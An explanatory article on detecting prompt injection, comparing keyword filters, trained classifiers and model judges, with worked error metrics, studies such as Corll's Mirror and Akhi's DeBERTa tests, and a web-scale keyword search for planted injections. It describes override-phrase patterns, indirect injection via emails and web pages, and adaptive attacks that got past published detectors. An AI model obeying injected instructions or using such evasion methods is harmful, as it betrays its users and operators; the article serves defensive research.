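# Prompt injection detection: trained classifiers, keyword filters and AI red teaming

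## Prompt injection, detectors and the errors they make

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. It affects software built on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker only needs a way to put text where the model will read it, not a stolen password or access to the model's code. OWASP, a nonprofit software security foundation, ranks prompt injection as the top security risk for these applications. One common defence is a detector, a component that labels text as injection or harmless before the main model acts on it. Detectors miss some attacks and block some harmless messages, and it is hard to build one that rarely does either.

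### How an email becomes an instruction

The developer of an email assistant might write a fixed instruction, the prompt, asking for a short summary of each incoming message and a list of points that need a reply. When a message arrives, the application adds it after the prompt and sends the joined text to the model. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, write the result as p‖d, the prompt p followed by the data d. The application has p and d separately, but the model receives a single string with at most a marker between them. If the email contains a command addressed to the assistant, the model may carry it out, because the command looks much like one in the prompt.

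In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes prompt injection to how language models work. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Nothing in this process separates data from instructions. Databases can separate the two, which is how programmers fixed SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They used parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data to the database separately so that the data can never run.

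In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the software developer Simon Willison wished for a similar cure, a model interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current model designs. Developers have since built something like it by labelling each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and training the model to give the tool's text less authority. The labels help, but according to Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, models identify the source of a text largely by how it sounds, even when the label names a different source. David C expects that prompt injection may never be completely fixed and advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact instead.

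The impact depends on what the assistant can do. One that only writes summaries can mislead its user. An agent, which is an AI system that can use tools to act, such as by sending email or browsing, can do more damage. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an injected email that gets the assistant to send spam without the user's approval. As a rule of thumb, David C suggests imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

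### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The email case is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the system reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the system, intended to override the developer's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) makes the same distinction and notes that in an indirect injection a third party mounts the attack and the person harmed is often the user. That user has typed nothing unusual and may never see the injected text.

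Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two (Willison, 2024). In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to make a model produce output that its developer has restricted, whereas in an injection the attacker tries to replace the model's task. The email that makes an assistant send spam need not ask for anything a safety rule forbids, since sending email is the assistant's job. An attacker can use an injection to deliver a jailbreak, but the distinction still matters to anyone building a detector. Jacob and colleagues found that some existing detectors treat jailbreaks as injections, and they list this among the likely causes of false alarms.

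According to *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, by the company Preamble, Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and Willison publicly proposed the name "prompt injection" that September. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) then measured the attack on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, using 35 sample application prompts. Simple handwritten inputs replaced the application's task in up to 58.6% of attempts and extracted its confidential prompt in up to 23.6%. These were all direct attacks. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect attacks, in which an attacker reaches a model through the web pages and emails it retrieves, without using the application.

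Perez and Ribeiro tested prompt injection on five versions of GPT-3. The attacks succeeded in 13.8% of attempts against the smallest version and 58.6% against the most capable. A plausible explanation is that a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following injected ones, in which case greater capability would not by itself have solved the problem.

### Where a detector sits

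A detector reads a text before the main model does. In the arrangement that Jacob and colleagues describe, text that the detector labels harmless goes on to the model unaltered, while flagged text goes no further and the sender of the query gets a refusal. Operators can choose a milder response, such as holding the message for human review or letting it through and recording the alarm. Much of the appeal is that none of these options requires retraining the main model, so a company can put a detector in front of a model that it rents.

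The maker of the email assistant can run a detector on whatever its application sends to the model, or the model's provider can run one on the traffic of all its customers. The provider's detector protects even developers who have never heard of prompt injection, but detection is harder there because much of the traffic is ordinary conversation. People have little reason to attack themselves, so nearly every alarm in those conversations is false.

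A check on the user's first message covers very little of the text an agent processes. The agent repeatedly calls tools, adds each result to its context, and continues from there. Each attachment or web page it opens adds unchecked text, which the detector also has to scan.

### How each kind of detector decides

A **keyword filter** flags text by checking it against a fixed list of words, phrases or regular expressions, which are search patterns with flexible parts. For example, a regular expression might match the word "invoice" followed by any number. The filter usually first converts the text to a standard form, for instance by making every letter lower case, and then tries each pattern in turn. In the simplest design, a single match is enough to flag the text, and a person can always check afterwards which pattern matched. The filter runs in a fraction of a second on any computer.

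The filter matches only the listed wording, whatever the text means. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) measured this limit by running the regular expressions of an open-source detector, with its other main components switched off, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. The patterns caught about 92% of the attacks that openly tried to override the model's instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtler indirect injections, which lack that tell-tale vocabulary. The figures come from the tool's own developer, who neither created the attacks nor used them to write the patterns.

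A trained classifier is a detector that has learned from labelled examples to give a text a score. The usual design today is a fine-tuned transformer. A transformer is the type of neural network that language models also use, and fine-tuning means taking a network already trained on a large body of general text and training it further for one task. These classifiers can be small. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while a large chatbot has many billions.

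The classifier first splits the email into tokens and looks up a vector for each, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector using the others around it, so the vector for "forward" differs between "I look forward to it" and "forward this to Anna". The network then condenses the text into one vector, h, multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, and adds the results and a constant to get z = w·h + b. The formula s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z into a score between 0 and 1. If z is 2, the score is about 0.88, and if z is −1, it is about 0.27.

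The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags a text. The classifier flags the email scoring 0.88 if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9. A score of 0.88 does not mean that 88 in 100 such emails are attacks unless someone has checked the scores against real traffic and adjusted them.

Training sets all the network's weights. The developer supplies thousands of labeled texts, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that injections score a little higher and harmless texts a little lower. Because the classifier learns from examples instead of using a fixed list of phrases, it can catch an attack with unfamiliar wording if that wording resembles its training texts. For the same reason, it can make mistakes when the texts it later processes differ from those it was trained on, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. It can also wrongly learn to flag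 harmless texts that merely share words or structure with attacks, an error known as over-defense.

Distribution shift makes some published scores hard to interpret. Munirathinam cites PromptSentinel-X, a 2026 classifier whose developer reported 98.49% accuracy and false alarms on 0.5% of harmless texts. The 465 test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, so the test contained little that was new to the classifier. In a test of that size, a 0.5% rate also means at most two false alarms.

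**A language model as judge.** The third kind of detector is a general-purpose language model. The developer writes instructions explaining what an injection is, inserts the suspect email, and requests an answer in a fixed form, such as "yes" or "no". A short program then blocks the email or lets it pass, depending on the answer. Some developers ask for a number instead and compare it with a threshold. Developers can change the judge's criteria by rewriting the instructions, without retraining the model. The instructions can also describe the application, which is useful because a request to forward a document might be normal for one assistant and alarming for another.

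Using a large model as a judge has two drawbacks. Every incoming text requires an additional run of a large model, which takes time and money. The judge also has to read the suspect email to assess it, and the email may contain instructions meant for the judge. Willison raised this second objection in September 2022, in the post that proposed the name "prompt injection". NIST makes the broader point that detection models are themselves open to attack, and adds that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they are guarding. This risk of shared failures weakens the case for using a copy of the main model as its own judge.

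### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 messages reach the email assistant, and 100 of them are injections. The detector flags 80 of the injections and 9 of the 900 harmless messages, so it misses 20 injections and correctly passes 891 harmless messages.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of injections that the detector flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| False negative rate | Share of injections that it misses (1 − recall) | 20 / 100 | 20% |
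| False positive rate | Share of harmless texts that it flags | 9 / 900 | 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are injections | 80 / 89 | about 90% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.90 × 0.80 / (0.90 + 0.80) | about 0.85 |

Readers often confuse the false positive rate with precision because both depend on the 9 harmless messages that were flagged. The false positive rate is those 9 divided by all harmless messages, while precision is the 80 flagged attacks divided by all 89 flagged messages. The false positive rate matters to a user whose email disappears, and precision matters to a security analyst who has to review the flagged messages. Precision also falls as attacks become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

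F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that flagged all 1,000 messages would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18. Accuracy, the share of all messages that the detector labels correctly, is less useful here. The detector in the earlier example reaches 97.1%, but one that never flagged anything would still reach 90%.

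### Moving the threshold

The figures above apply to one threshold setting. If the operator lowers the threshold because of the 20 missed attacks, the detector will still flag every message it flagged before, plus some new ones. It might now catch 92 injections and flag 45 harmless emails. Recall would rise to 92%, but the false positive rate would go from 1% to 5% and precision would drop to 67%. If users complain and the operator raises the threshold well above its first setting, the detector might flag just 1 harmless email but catch only 60 injections.

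The trade-off between false positives and missed attacks exists because some harmless emails score higher than some attacks, so no threshold can put all of them on the correct side. Reducing both errors together takes a classifier that separates the two groups better. It is therefore unfair to compare two detectors at the thresholds their makers chose, since one may catch more attacks only because it flags more of everything. Jacob and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how many injections each detector catches at the same low false positive rate.

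The right threshold depends on the application. F1 is highest for the original threshold, at 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the lower one and 0.75 for the higher, but it gives precision and recall equal weight, and an operator may not. If the assistant can send money, a missed attack could do far more harm than 45 delayed emails. The higher threshold may be the sensible choice for an assistant that only sorts newsletters.

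Keyword filters have no adjustable threshold unless the developer gives each pattern a weight. Operators instead add or remove patterns, which has a similar but cruder effect. Adding a pattern can only increase the number of texts flagged, whether harmful or harmless.

### Red teaming and attackers who react

Red teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system fail so that its weaknesses can be fixed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from the military through cybersecurity to AI, and criticises its narrowing from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in individual models. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* has a broader scope, covering "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". For the email assistant, that system includes the detector, the model and the permission to send mail. People may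 carry out the attacks, either alone or with automated tools in a human-AI team. In automated red teaming, a program or AI model writes and revises the attacks, and often a second model judges whether each one worked. Studies usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or scenarios, depending on the study, in which an attack achieves its goal.

All this takes more work than running a detector on a stored collection of old attacks, which lets anyone repeat the test and compare two detectors on identical texts. A stored collection also works fairly well for measuring the false positive rate, because people who send ordinary email do not rewrite it in response to the detector. But a recall of 80% describes only attacks written before the test, often by someone who knew nothing about the detector, and a real attacker who is blocked can try something else.

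If each new attempt had an independent 20% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance may be lower if all ten are versions of one bad idea, but it can be higher if the attacker learns from each failure. NIST cautions that evaluations capture a single moment and may underestimate attackers with more time, more resources or better luck.

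In a small experiment by Munirathinam, one detector, which compares incoming text with known attacks while allowing for substituted words, caught 19 of 20 attacks. When the attacker adapted to the way the detector scores text, the detector caught none of 20. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance. In a larger test in 2025, Zhan and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past all eight published defences against indirect injection that they tried, with success rates above 50%.

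Combining detectors may help. In another of Munirathinam's trials, a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style caught every attack at first, but none once the attacker adapted. The full set of detectors still caught all 20 adapted attacks, and caught 14 with the trained classifier switched off. But those attacks targeted only the style detector, and an attacker who tried to defeat the whole combination might have done better.

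## Fixed patterns against a small trained classifier

Early open-source tools against prompt injection relied partly on lists of known phrases. Rebuff, released in 2023, compared incoming text with stored fragments of attacks. Vigil, from the same year, used YARA rules, a pattern format malware analysts use to recognise malicious files. Both tools also ran other checks. Rebuff's developers called it a prototype, and Vigil's creator, Adam Swanda, did not expect anyone to use it directly in production, according to Help Net Security's *Vigil*.

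Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested the pattern scanners of Vigil and Rebuff on 11,000 attempts to extract an application's confidential prompt and 1,000 harmless requests. Vigil's rules caught 24.8% of the attacks, and Rebuff's caught 33% with no false alarms. Some attacks got through using a verb that was missing from both lists. The test was hard for pattern scanners because only three of the eleven classes of attack contained the phrases the rules target in plain spelling.

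Vigil also included a trained classifier from the company Protect AI, which caught 98.6% of the same attacks and flagged 5% of the harmless requests. By default, however, Vigil flagged a request only if the rules, the classifier and a search for similar known attacks all flagged it, so it could catch no more attacks than the rules alone.

### The Mirror study

*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, March 2026) compared three detectors on 524 texts in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, of which 248 were attacks and 276 were harmless. The first was a set of 75 regular expressions that Corll wrote by hand, covering ten categories of attack. The second was a classifier, much simpler than Protect AI's, that Corll trained on 5,000 other texts. The third was the 22-million-parameter version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which Corll ran without further training.

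| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate | Median time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 patterns | 14.1% | 99.2% | 24.7% | not given | under 1 ms |
| Linear classifier | 96.0% | 88.5% | 92.1% | 11.2% (31 of 276) | 0.13 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 44.4% | 88.7% | 59.1% | 5.1% (14 of 276) | 49 ms |

The patterns were almost always right when they flagged something, but they missed about six attacks in seven. The classifier missed 10 of the 248 attacks.

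Corll presents the pattern figures as results on the same evaluation data, but the 99.2% precision cannot come from these 524 texts. A recall of 14.1% would mean the patterns caught 35 attacks. Precision would then be 100% with no false alarms and 97.2% with one. A precision of 99.2% requires more than a hundred flagged texts, so Corll probably ran the patterns on a larger collection. This hardly changes the comparison, because the gap in recall is so wide.

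Corll estimated the uncertainty by resampling the test set 10,000 times, each time drawing 524 cases at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating each measure. The middle 95% of the results ran from 93.4% to 98.3% for the classifier's recall, 84.4% to 92.1% for precision, and 89.5% to 94.3% for F1. These intervals account for chance in which cases were included in the test set, but not for differences between the test set and real traffic.

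A false positive rate of 11.2% would be a problem for the email assistant with 900 harmless messages and 100 injections. The classifier would flag about 101 harmless messages along with 96 injections, so about half of its alarms would be false. Corll intends the classifier as the first of several layers, with slower checks behind it for doubtful cases, and keeps the patterns as another layer. If a later check can overturn an alarm, a false positive delays a harmless email instead of blocking it.

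Speed is no longer much of a reason to prefer patterns, because a linear classifier also takes well under a millisecond on a short text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) cited speed as its reason for searching 1.2 billion web pages by keyword.

### From pieces of words to a decision

Corll's classifier is a linear support vector machine. It cuts each word into overlapping pieces of three, four and five characters, counting the space at either end as a character. The word "ignore" yields 15 pieces, including "ign", "gnor" and "ignor". The classifier uses at most 15,000 different pieces, each of which occurred in at least five training texts. It records only whether a piece is present, not how many times it appears.

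Each piece has a weight, which is positive if the piece points towards an attack and negative if it points towards a harmless text. The score of a text is

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where xⱼ is 1 if the text contains piece j and 0 if it does not, wⱼ is the weight of that piece, and b is a constant. The classifier flags the text if the score is above zero. A transformer classifier ends with the same kind of sum, but here the numbers that go into it are simply ones and zeros.

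Training sets the weights and the constant. In its textbook form, the method looks for the values that minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, the second sum runs over all training texts, and yᵢ is +1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless text. A training text adds nothing to the second term if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. Otherwise it adds more the further it falls short. The first term keeps the weights small, which has the effect of making the gap between the two classes as wide as possible. The constant C, which Corll set to 1, determines how heavily a badly placed text counts against a wide gap.

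A pattern that looks for "ignore" followed within a few words by "previous" would flag the invented message "Please ignore the previous invoice, as the corrected one is attached," because the pattern checks nothing else. Suppose that, in the classifier, the pieces of "ignore" add up to +1.3 and those of "previous" to +0.8, while "please" comes to −0.2, "invoice" to −1.1, "corrected" to −0.6 and "attached" to −0.7. With the other words at zero and b at −0.4, the score is −0.9 and the message passes, because the business vocabulary outweighs the two suspicious words. Whoever writes the pattern could add exceptions for invoices, meeting times and draft contracts, but would have to think of each one.

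The sum can also give the wrong result. With the same weights, the equally harmless message "Please ignore the previous one" scores +1.5 because it has no business vocabulary to lower the total.

No piece extends from one word into the next, so the classifier also ignores word order and gives "Anna paid Ben" the same score as "Ben paid Anna". It cannot distinguish an attack from an article that quotes one to explain it. When Corll tested it on 2,386 documents about security, such as white papers and write-ups of hacking contests, it flagged 51.9% of them. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 reduced this to 12.3%, though a higher threshold also lets more attacks through. Prompt Guard 2, which does take word order into account, flagged 21.3% at its standard setting.

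### Why each attack has a harmless counterpart

A classifier learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data, even if that has nothing to do with attacks. If the attacks in a collection are mostly short and the harmless texts are mostly long emails, length alone will separate them fairly well. In Corll's project, classifiers trained on loosely organised data gave weight to fragments of words like "secret" and "password". These fragments indicate that a text is about confidential matters, but many such texts are harmless.

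Corll therefore sorted the training texts into 32 cells, one for each combination of eight attack types and four languages. The attack types include overriding instructions, extracting confidential data and planting instructions in outside material. Within a cell, the attacks and the harmless texts are similar in format, topic and length, so a classifier can't use these features to tell them apart. A typical English cell has 234 attacks and 199 harmless texts, and a typical Arabic one has 22 and 19. Corll filled 31 cells from public sources but found too few valid Russian examples of one attack type to fill the last.

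Corll had to clean the public collections as well as sort them. About a third of the 167 texts Corll discarded after review were requests for offensive or dangerous content mislabelled as prompt injection. Corll also found that nearly a fifth of an earlier test set overlapped with the unmatched training data, which would have made that data look far better than it was. For the final study, Corll set the 524 test texts aside before training and checked that none appeared in the training set.

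In an earlier round of the project, Corll isolated the effect of matching fairly well by training the same kind of classifier on different mixtures of matched and unmatched texts, three times per mixture. F1 averaged 0.837 with matched texts only, 0.819 with equal parts and 0.788 with unmatched texts only. Matching improved F1 consistently but modestly, so most of the classifier's lead over the patterns must come simply from learning weights.

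Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a larger effect on false alarms. They trained another simple weighted-sum classifier on the tool results that an agent reads. With ordinary training data, it flagged 81% of harmless notices that had the same formatting as an attack. The share fell to 4% when they added both notices of this kind and copies of the attacked conversations without the injection to the training data.

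The improved classifier still needed a new threshold for each application. Kale and Vishwanath tested it on applications absent from its training. When they set the threshold using the new application's own traffic, it caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. With the threshold from the training applications, it caught only 38%.

### What the comparison with Prompt Guard 2 can support

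Prompt Guard 2 missed 138 of Corll's 248 attacks, although it is a much larger model than the linear classifier. Part of the difference comes from the thresholds. At the settings Corll used, the linear classifier flagged 31 harmless texts and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14. A lower threshold would have let Prompt Guard 2 catch more attacks.

Meta also built Prompt Guard 2 for a narrower job. According to its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, it labels a text malicious only if the text explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions. Corll's attacks also include attempts to extract hidden information, which need not override any instructions. Meta had used a broader definition in the first Prompt Guard but found it too broad to be useful. In the tests in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), that version caught 90% of attacks but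 flagged 69% of harmless texts, many of them ordinary documentation and how-to guides.

Language may also have contributed to the misses. Meta evaluated Prompt Guard 2 in eight languages, and English is the only one of them in Corll's test. Meta's documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, suggests the 22-million-parameter version for developers who deal only with English. But about three quarters of the attacks in Corll's training cells are in English. If the test has a similar mix, roughly 60 of its attacks are in other languages, and even if Prompt Guard 2 missed all of those, it would still have missed more than 70 English attacks. Corll reports that the larger, multilingual version had nearly the same recall.

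The linear classifier also had the advantage of training on the same kinds of text as those in the test. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on an application's own data, but Corll deliberately used it as released. The result shows that a tiny classifier trained on well-chosen data can outperform a larger one trained without such data. Testing whether the linear method itself is better would require training both models on the same 5,000 texts.

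### Attacks of a kind absent from training

No text from Corll's test appeared in training, but the test covered the same eight attack types and four languages, so the 96% recall applies to new examples of familiar attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this familiarity can matter, using 18 public collections with about 105,000 texts. Fomin's classifier was a weighted sum of a language model's internal values as it reads a text. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, was 0.997 when the test texts came from the same collections as the training texts. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole collection at a time and tested on that. On one collection, accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 69.1%.

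Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, ran a stricter test in November 2026 by withholding whole types of attack. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts from templates. Most consist of a task, such as summarising, and a short document in quotation marks, with an extra instruction either inside the document or after it. The label depends on the purpose of that instruction. A note in an invoice asking someone to correct the due date is harmless, while an instruction to switch off the assistant's filters is an attack wherever it appears. A rule based on position alone would correctly label only 54.4% of these prompts.

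Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a transformer of the same family as Prompt Guard 2, on 4,212 of the prompts. These included no attacks that were encoded, split into parts or written in languages other than English. Those three types made up 488 of the 811 attacks in the test, which also had 418 harmless prompts. When Akhi tested the same model on a random tenth of the training prompts, it scored 100%. Most of those prompts shared their first 50 characters with another prompt the model had trained on, so the perfect score meant little.

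With the three attack types withheld, accuracy was 75.5%. The classifier caught 533 attacks, missed 278 and flagged 24 harmless prompts, which gives a precision of 95.7%, a recall of 65.7% and a false positive rate of 5.7%. In a repeat of the experiment, every missed attack belonged to a withheld type. The classifier caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the encoded ones. Neither more training data nor a larger version of the model consistently improved the results.

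### How flagging everything can win

The classifier's F1 was 77.9%, while a rule that calls every prompt malicious scored 79.5% on the same test. The 1.6-point difference is smaller than the 3.4-point variation between training runs, so the order could easily reverse. But a useful classifier should score well above such a rule, and this one did not, mostly because of the make-up of the test.

A detector that flags every input has a recall of 100% and a precision of p, the share of test inputs that are attacks. Its F1 is then 2p/(1 + p), which rises as attacks become more common.

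| Test | Share of attacks | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant example | 10% | 18% |
| Corll | 47% | 64% |
| Akhi | 66% | 79.5% |
| Gakh and Bahsi | 92% | 96% |

F1 does not count the harmless texts that a detector correctly lets through. Akhi's classifier let through 394 harmless texts, while the rule let through none. The classifier made 302 errors and the rule made 418, yet the rule has the higher F1 because it catches all 811 attacks. If the test had contained only 418 attacks, with the same mix of attacks, the classifier's F1 would have been about 77% and the rule's 67%. In Corll's test, Prompt Guard 2 also has a lower F1 than the rule, 59.1% against 64%, although it flagged only one in twenty harmless texts. Gakh and Bahsi noticed the same problem in their data and chose thresholds using a version of F1 that weights precision far more than recall.

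Two thirds of the test prompts were attacks, which also makes a classifier from the company deepset look better than it would on mostly harmless messages. Akhi ran it without further training, and it caught all 811 attacks but flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts, or 79.4%. Its precision was still 71%, and its F1 was 83%, higher than that of Akhi's classifier. Its accuracy was 73%, only 7 points above what flagging every prompt would achieve. With 900 harmless messages and 100 injections, a detector with the same error rates would have a precision of about 12%.

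The classifier flagged all 322 harmless prompts that combined a task with a document, and these made up nearly all of its false alarms. An email assistant handles this kind of text all day. On deepset's own public test set, the same classifier caught 98.3% of the injections and flagged none of the harmless texts. On Fomin's much larger collection, it caught 99.8% of attacks and flagged 82.4% of harmless texts, nearly the same result as on Akhi's.

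Results for Protect AI's classifier also varied widely between tests. The version that caught 98.6% of the attacks in Gakh and Bahsi's test caught 48% in an early test by Corll and 8% of the indirect injections in Fomin's test. In Akhi's test it had the highest accuracy, 93.6%, and caught all 300 encoded attacks, but that test included no harmless encoded texts. When Akhi wrote 50 for a separate test, the classifier flagged 44.

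Akhi's own classifier developed the same fault after Akhi added 24 attacks of the encoded and split types to its training data. Accuracy on a test made up of the remaining attacks of those types and the harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. In the separate test, recall on encoded attacks rose from 23.3% to 96%, but the share of harmless encoded texts that the classifier correctly let through fell from 92% to 9.3%. The training data had no harmless text in either form, so the classifier learned to treat the form itself as a sign of an attack. Akhi plans to add harmless examples in the same forms, as Corll did for each type of attack.

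## Keyword search across 1.2 billion web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which first appeared in April 2026, was an early large-scale count of prompt injections on the public web. Khodayari and colleagues searched more than 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 phrases. They used a keyword list, although such lists missed most attacks in the controlled tests above, because they judged trained classifiers too expensive to run on so many pages.

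The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly releases snapshots of the web. According to Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), that month's snapshot contains 2.61 billion pages, so the search covered a little under half of it. The researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines that find machines by scanning internet addresses and so can reach servers that no web page links to.

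### Compiling the list

Khodayari and colleagues began with phrases from research papers, blog posts, industry reports and public demonstrations of attacks. Many of these phrases followed a few patterns, such as telling a model to drop its instructions or take on a different role. The researchers split each pattern into parts, listed other ways to word each part, and combined them. A pattern with six verbs, five adjectives and eight nouns, for example, would yield 240 phrases. After they removed duplicates, 3,963 phrases remained.

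The researchers used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which finds all 3,963 phrases in a single reading of each page instead of one reading per phrase. It arranges the phrases in a tree, where those with the same opening letters share a branch, and follows the tree while reading the page one character at a time. Suppose the list contains "invoice due" and "voice memo", and the page contains "invoice memo". The algorithm follows the first phrase as far as the space, but the next letter is an "m" instead of a "d". It doesn't need to go back, because the tree records that the last six characters, "voice" and the space, also begin the second phrase. The search time therefore depends mainly on the length of the page and hardly at all on the number of phrases.

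### Checking the matches

The search produced 31,206 matches, and the researchers accepted 15,387 of them (49%) as real injections. They had to check the matches because a phrase on the list can also appear in a tutorial, a code example or a news article about prompt injection.

The researchers accepted all 7,887 matches in HTTP headers without review. Headers are technical information that a server sends ahead of the page and browsers do not display. The researchers reasoned that these phrases have no ordinary use there. That is plausible, but it means nobody individually checked about half of the "verified" injections. Of the 23,319 matches elsewhere, 7,500 (about 32%) passed review.

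For that review, the researchers extracted the 1,000 characters around each match and grouped nearly identical matches. They read a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn which harmless kinds kept recurring, and gave the same label to other matches with the same surrounding code, URL parameters and page topic. They then opened representative pages in a browser and read the remaining undecided matches one at a time. They counted a match as an injection if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system, but not if it described or quoted such an instruction. Two reviewers divided the work and cross-checked 200 entries from each other's share.

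The share of matches that are real injections depends heavily on where one searches. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) compiled 3,721 phrases in much the same way and searched for them in a month of posts on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. After excluding text by AI review tools and by each project's owners, the study had 123 matches, of which only 7 were real injections. Of the 116 false positives, 53 were ordinary English and 41 were security discussions or tests of detectors and similar filters. The study then switched to a detector that does not depend on wording.

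### What the injections were for and where they were

Khodayari and colleagues report injections on 11,722 pages. They found 2,046 of these through Censys and Shodan, where they searched only for pages containing a listed phrase, so these pages cannot be used to estimate how common injections are. In the Common Crawl sample, 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 1 in 124,000, had a verified injection. These pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample (a host is roughly a website), and one host had 2,180 injections.

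The researchers also sorted the injections from all three sources by purpose. The shares add up to more than 100% because some injections have several purposes.

| Purpose | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replacing the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 17% |
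| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

Website owners probably wrote most of the prompt injections, since 78% were in a site's own content. About 20% were in content that third parties had posted on a platform. Many are meant more to keep AI crawlers away than to attack users. A detector might still reasonably flag them, because they are also meant to override the model's task.

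About 51% of the injections were in headers and 47% in the body of the response, with the rest in files that sites publish for crawlers. Around 70% were in places that browsers never display, including headers, code comments and metadata. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers opened those pages in January 2026, styling hid 2,703 of these injections from readers, and 236 were visible. Nearly all the others were no longer there.

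Of the pages that had an injection in October 2025 and an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had one in that copy. This method leaves out pages whose owners removed an injection before October 2025, so it makes injections look longer-lasting than they are. About a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone by January.

The researchers tested 100 of the injections by giving each page to 13 models in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when a model received only the page's plain text, which doesn't show that the instruction was hidden. It was 0.2% for the full server response, but in about a quarter of those runs the model gave no usable answer, mainly because the input was too long.

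### What a classifier would have cost

Collecting and searching the data took about four weeks on 50 parallel workers. That is about 33,600 worker-hours, or a tenth of a second of worker time per page.

Published speeds and prices allow an illustrative estimate for a classifier. According to Meta, the small version of Prompt Guard 2 takes 19.3 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. The model can't read more than 512 tokens at once, so longer pages must be split. The company Groq charges $0.03 per million tokens to run the same model, according to its product page *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*.

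The amount of text a classifier must process depends on whether it reads a page's code or only its text. The pages that Khodayari and colleagues searched average about 183,000 characters including code, or about 46,000 tokens at four characters per token. The text alone is much shorter, about 1,000 tokens per page in the web collection that the company Essential AI describes in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025).

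| What the classifier reads on 1.2 billion pages | Tokens | A100 hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens of text | 0.6 trillion | 6,400 | $18,000 |
| All the text | 1.2 trillion | 13,000 | $36,000 |
| The full page source | 55 trillion | 580,000 | $1.6 million |

Large projects have run classifiers faster than this, partly by using newer chips. Essential AI ran a 500-million-parameter classifier on 23.6 billion documents in about 90,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 1.2 billion documents would take about 4,600 chip-hours. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports running a small classifier over 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the text of 1.2 billion pages would take about 480 chip-hours.

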